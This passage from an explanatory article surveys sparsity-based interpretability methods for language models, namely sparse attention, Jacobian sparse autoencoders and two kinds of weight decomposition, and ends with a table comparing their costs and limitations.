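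Sparse attention also made connections between features easier to trace. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse GPT-2 carried 80% of the influence from features for "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than 40 heads in the original model.

However, the circuits describe the retrained model and may not match the original. The most important heads overlapped by about 40–50% between the two versions of GPT-2. Individual attention links overlapped by only 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. The MLP layers also remain dense, so the method shows which tokens exchange information more clearly than it shows what the model computes from that information.

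### Sparse connections between autoencoder features

Jacobian sparse autoencoders address the MLP layers without changing the model. Farnik and colleagues train one autoencoder on a layer's inputs and another on its outputs, and penalise the connections between their features. The Jacobian is a table of slopes. Its entry Jᵢⱼ is the rate at which output feature i changes when input feature j changes slightly. Training minimises

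‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + (λ/k²) Σᵢⱼ |Jᵢⱼ|

where x and y are the layer's inputs and outputs, and k is the number of active features on each side. With 32,000 features on each side, the full table has about a billion entries per token. But only active features matter, so with k = 32 the method has to compute only 32², or 1,024, of them.

The penalty greatly reduced the number of large slopes. At a well-chosen λ, the autoencoders preserved the model's predictions almost as well as ordinary ones, and their features got similar interpretability scores. The slopes were also much sparser in trained transformers than in ones with random weights. This suggests that the method finds structure the model has learned, which the interpretability scores of ordinary autoencoders do not establish.

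A small slope does not guarantee that a large change in the input would have little effect, so the researchers tested large changes by lowering input features by 1, when their median value was 2.5. In 97.7% of cases, the slope predicted the change in the output feature almost exactly.

Training a pair of autoencoders took 72 minutes in a small test, and training a single ordinary one took 33, so the penalty itself adds little training time. But the method covers only one MLP layer at a time and leaves out attention. The penalty also applies separately to each token, so a feature could depend on a few inputs for one token and a different few for another, and have many connections overall. The researchers found that strongly connected pairs of features were generally interpretable, but that the connections were difficult to explain properly.

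### Splitting dense weights into simpler parts

Parameter decomposition divides the weights themselves into components. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) sets three conditions: the components must add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be necessary on any one input, and each should be simple. For example, take the matrix

(3 1; 1 3) = (2 2; 2 2) + (1 −1; −1 1)

where a semicolon starts a new row. On the input (1, 1), the second component outputs zero, so only the first is needed. On (1, −1), only the second is needed. If the model receives only multiples of these two inputs, one component is enough each time, although none of the original weights is zero.

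This resembles activation sparsity, because the set of necessary components changes with the input. Bushnaq and colleagues, whose decomposition of a 67-million-parameter model appeared earlier, applied the approach to attention layers, which autoencoders and transcoders have handled poorly. The approach requires training the components, along with a way to predict which ones each input needs. A commenter on Bushnaq and colleagues' post notes that it would be hard to separate many circuits in one layer with this method if all of them are active on every token. Components also communicate through the residual stream, so Turner and colleagues expect the connections between them to contain interference weights too.

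In sparse weight decomposition (August 2026), Yan and colleagues split each dense matrix into two sparse ones, so that each component instead has only a few inputs and outputs. They compared this with transcoders and a modified form of Bushnaq and colleagues' method by replacing one MLP matrix at a time in GPT-2 and several Qwen models. The replacements had nearly equal losses. With sparse weight decomposition, substantially fewer connections had to be kept to preserve a model's performance on a task, or removed to damage it. Fitting the sparse matrices also took less than 1% as much text as training the alternatives. For the GPT-2 matrix, it took a few thousand tokens, while the alternatives took about a million.

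The researchers also split the GPT-2 matrix exactly into two dense ones to check whether the sparse connections mattered. The resulting circuits needed more connections, so splitting the matrix alone was not enough. A version that used only the weights, with no text, reproduced the matrix more accurately but predicted text less well at high sparsity.

There is less evidence that people can understand the resulting units. Of six highly ranked units in a circuit for comparing years, four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements. Different starting values or calibration text can produce different units, and some units interact through the MLP's activation function. So a small circuit found this way is one possible description of the computation, and others may work equally well.

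### Comparing the methods

| Method | What becomes sparse | Main cost | What remains hard to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Active features | Training an autoencoder for each location in the model | Connections between features |
| Softmax linear units | Active neurons | Training a new model | Features spread over weakly active neurons |
| Weight-sparse training | Weights, and so connections between neurons and channels | 100–1,000 times the compute of a comparable dense model | Existing dense models, and remaining polysemantic nodes |
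| Sparse attention | Links between tokens | 7–14 days on one GPU in the tests | MLP layers and the original model's circuits |
| Jacobian sparse autoencoders | Active features and their connections on each token | About twice the training time of one autoencoder | Attention, and circuits that span several layers |
| Parameter decomposition | Weight components needed on each input | Training the components and a way to select them | Connections between components, and circuits that are always active |
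| Sparse weight decomposition | Each unit's inputs and outputs | A small amount of text for one matrix, with further training for a whole model | The meaning of most units, and which of many possible decompositions to use |
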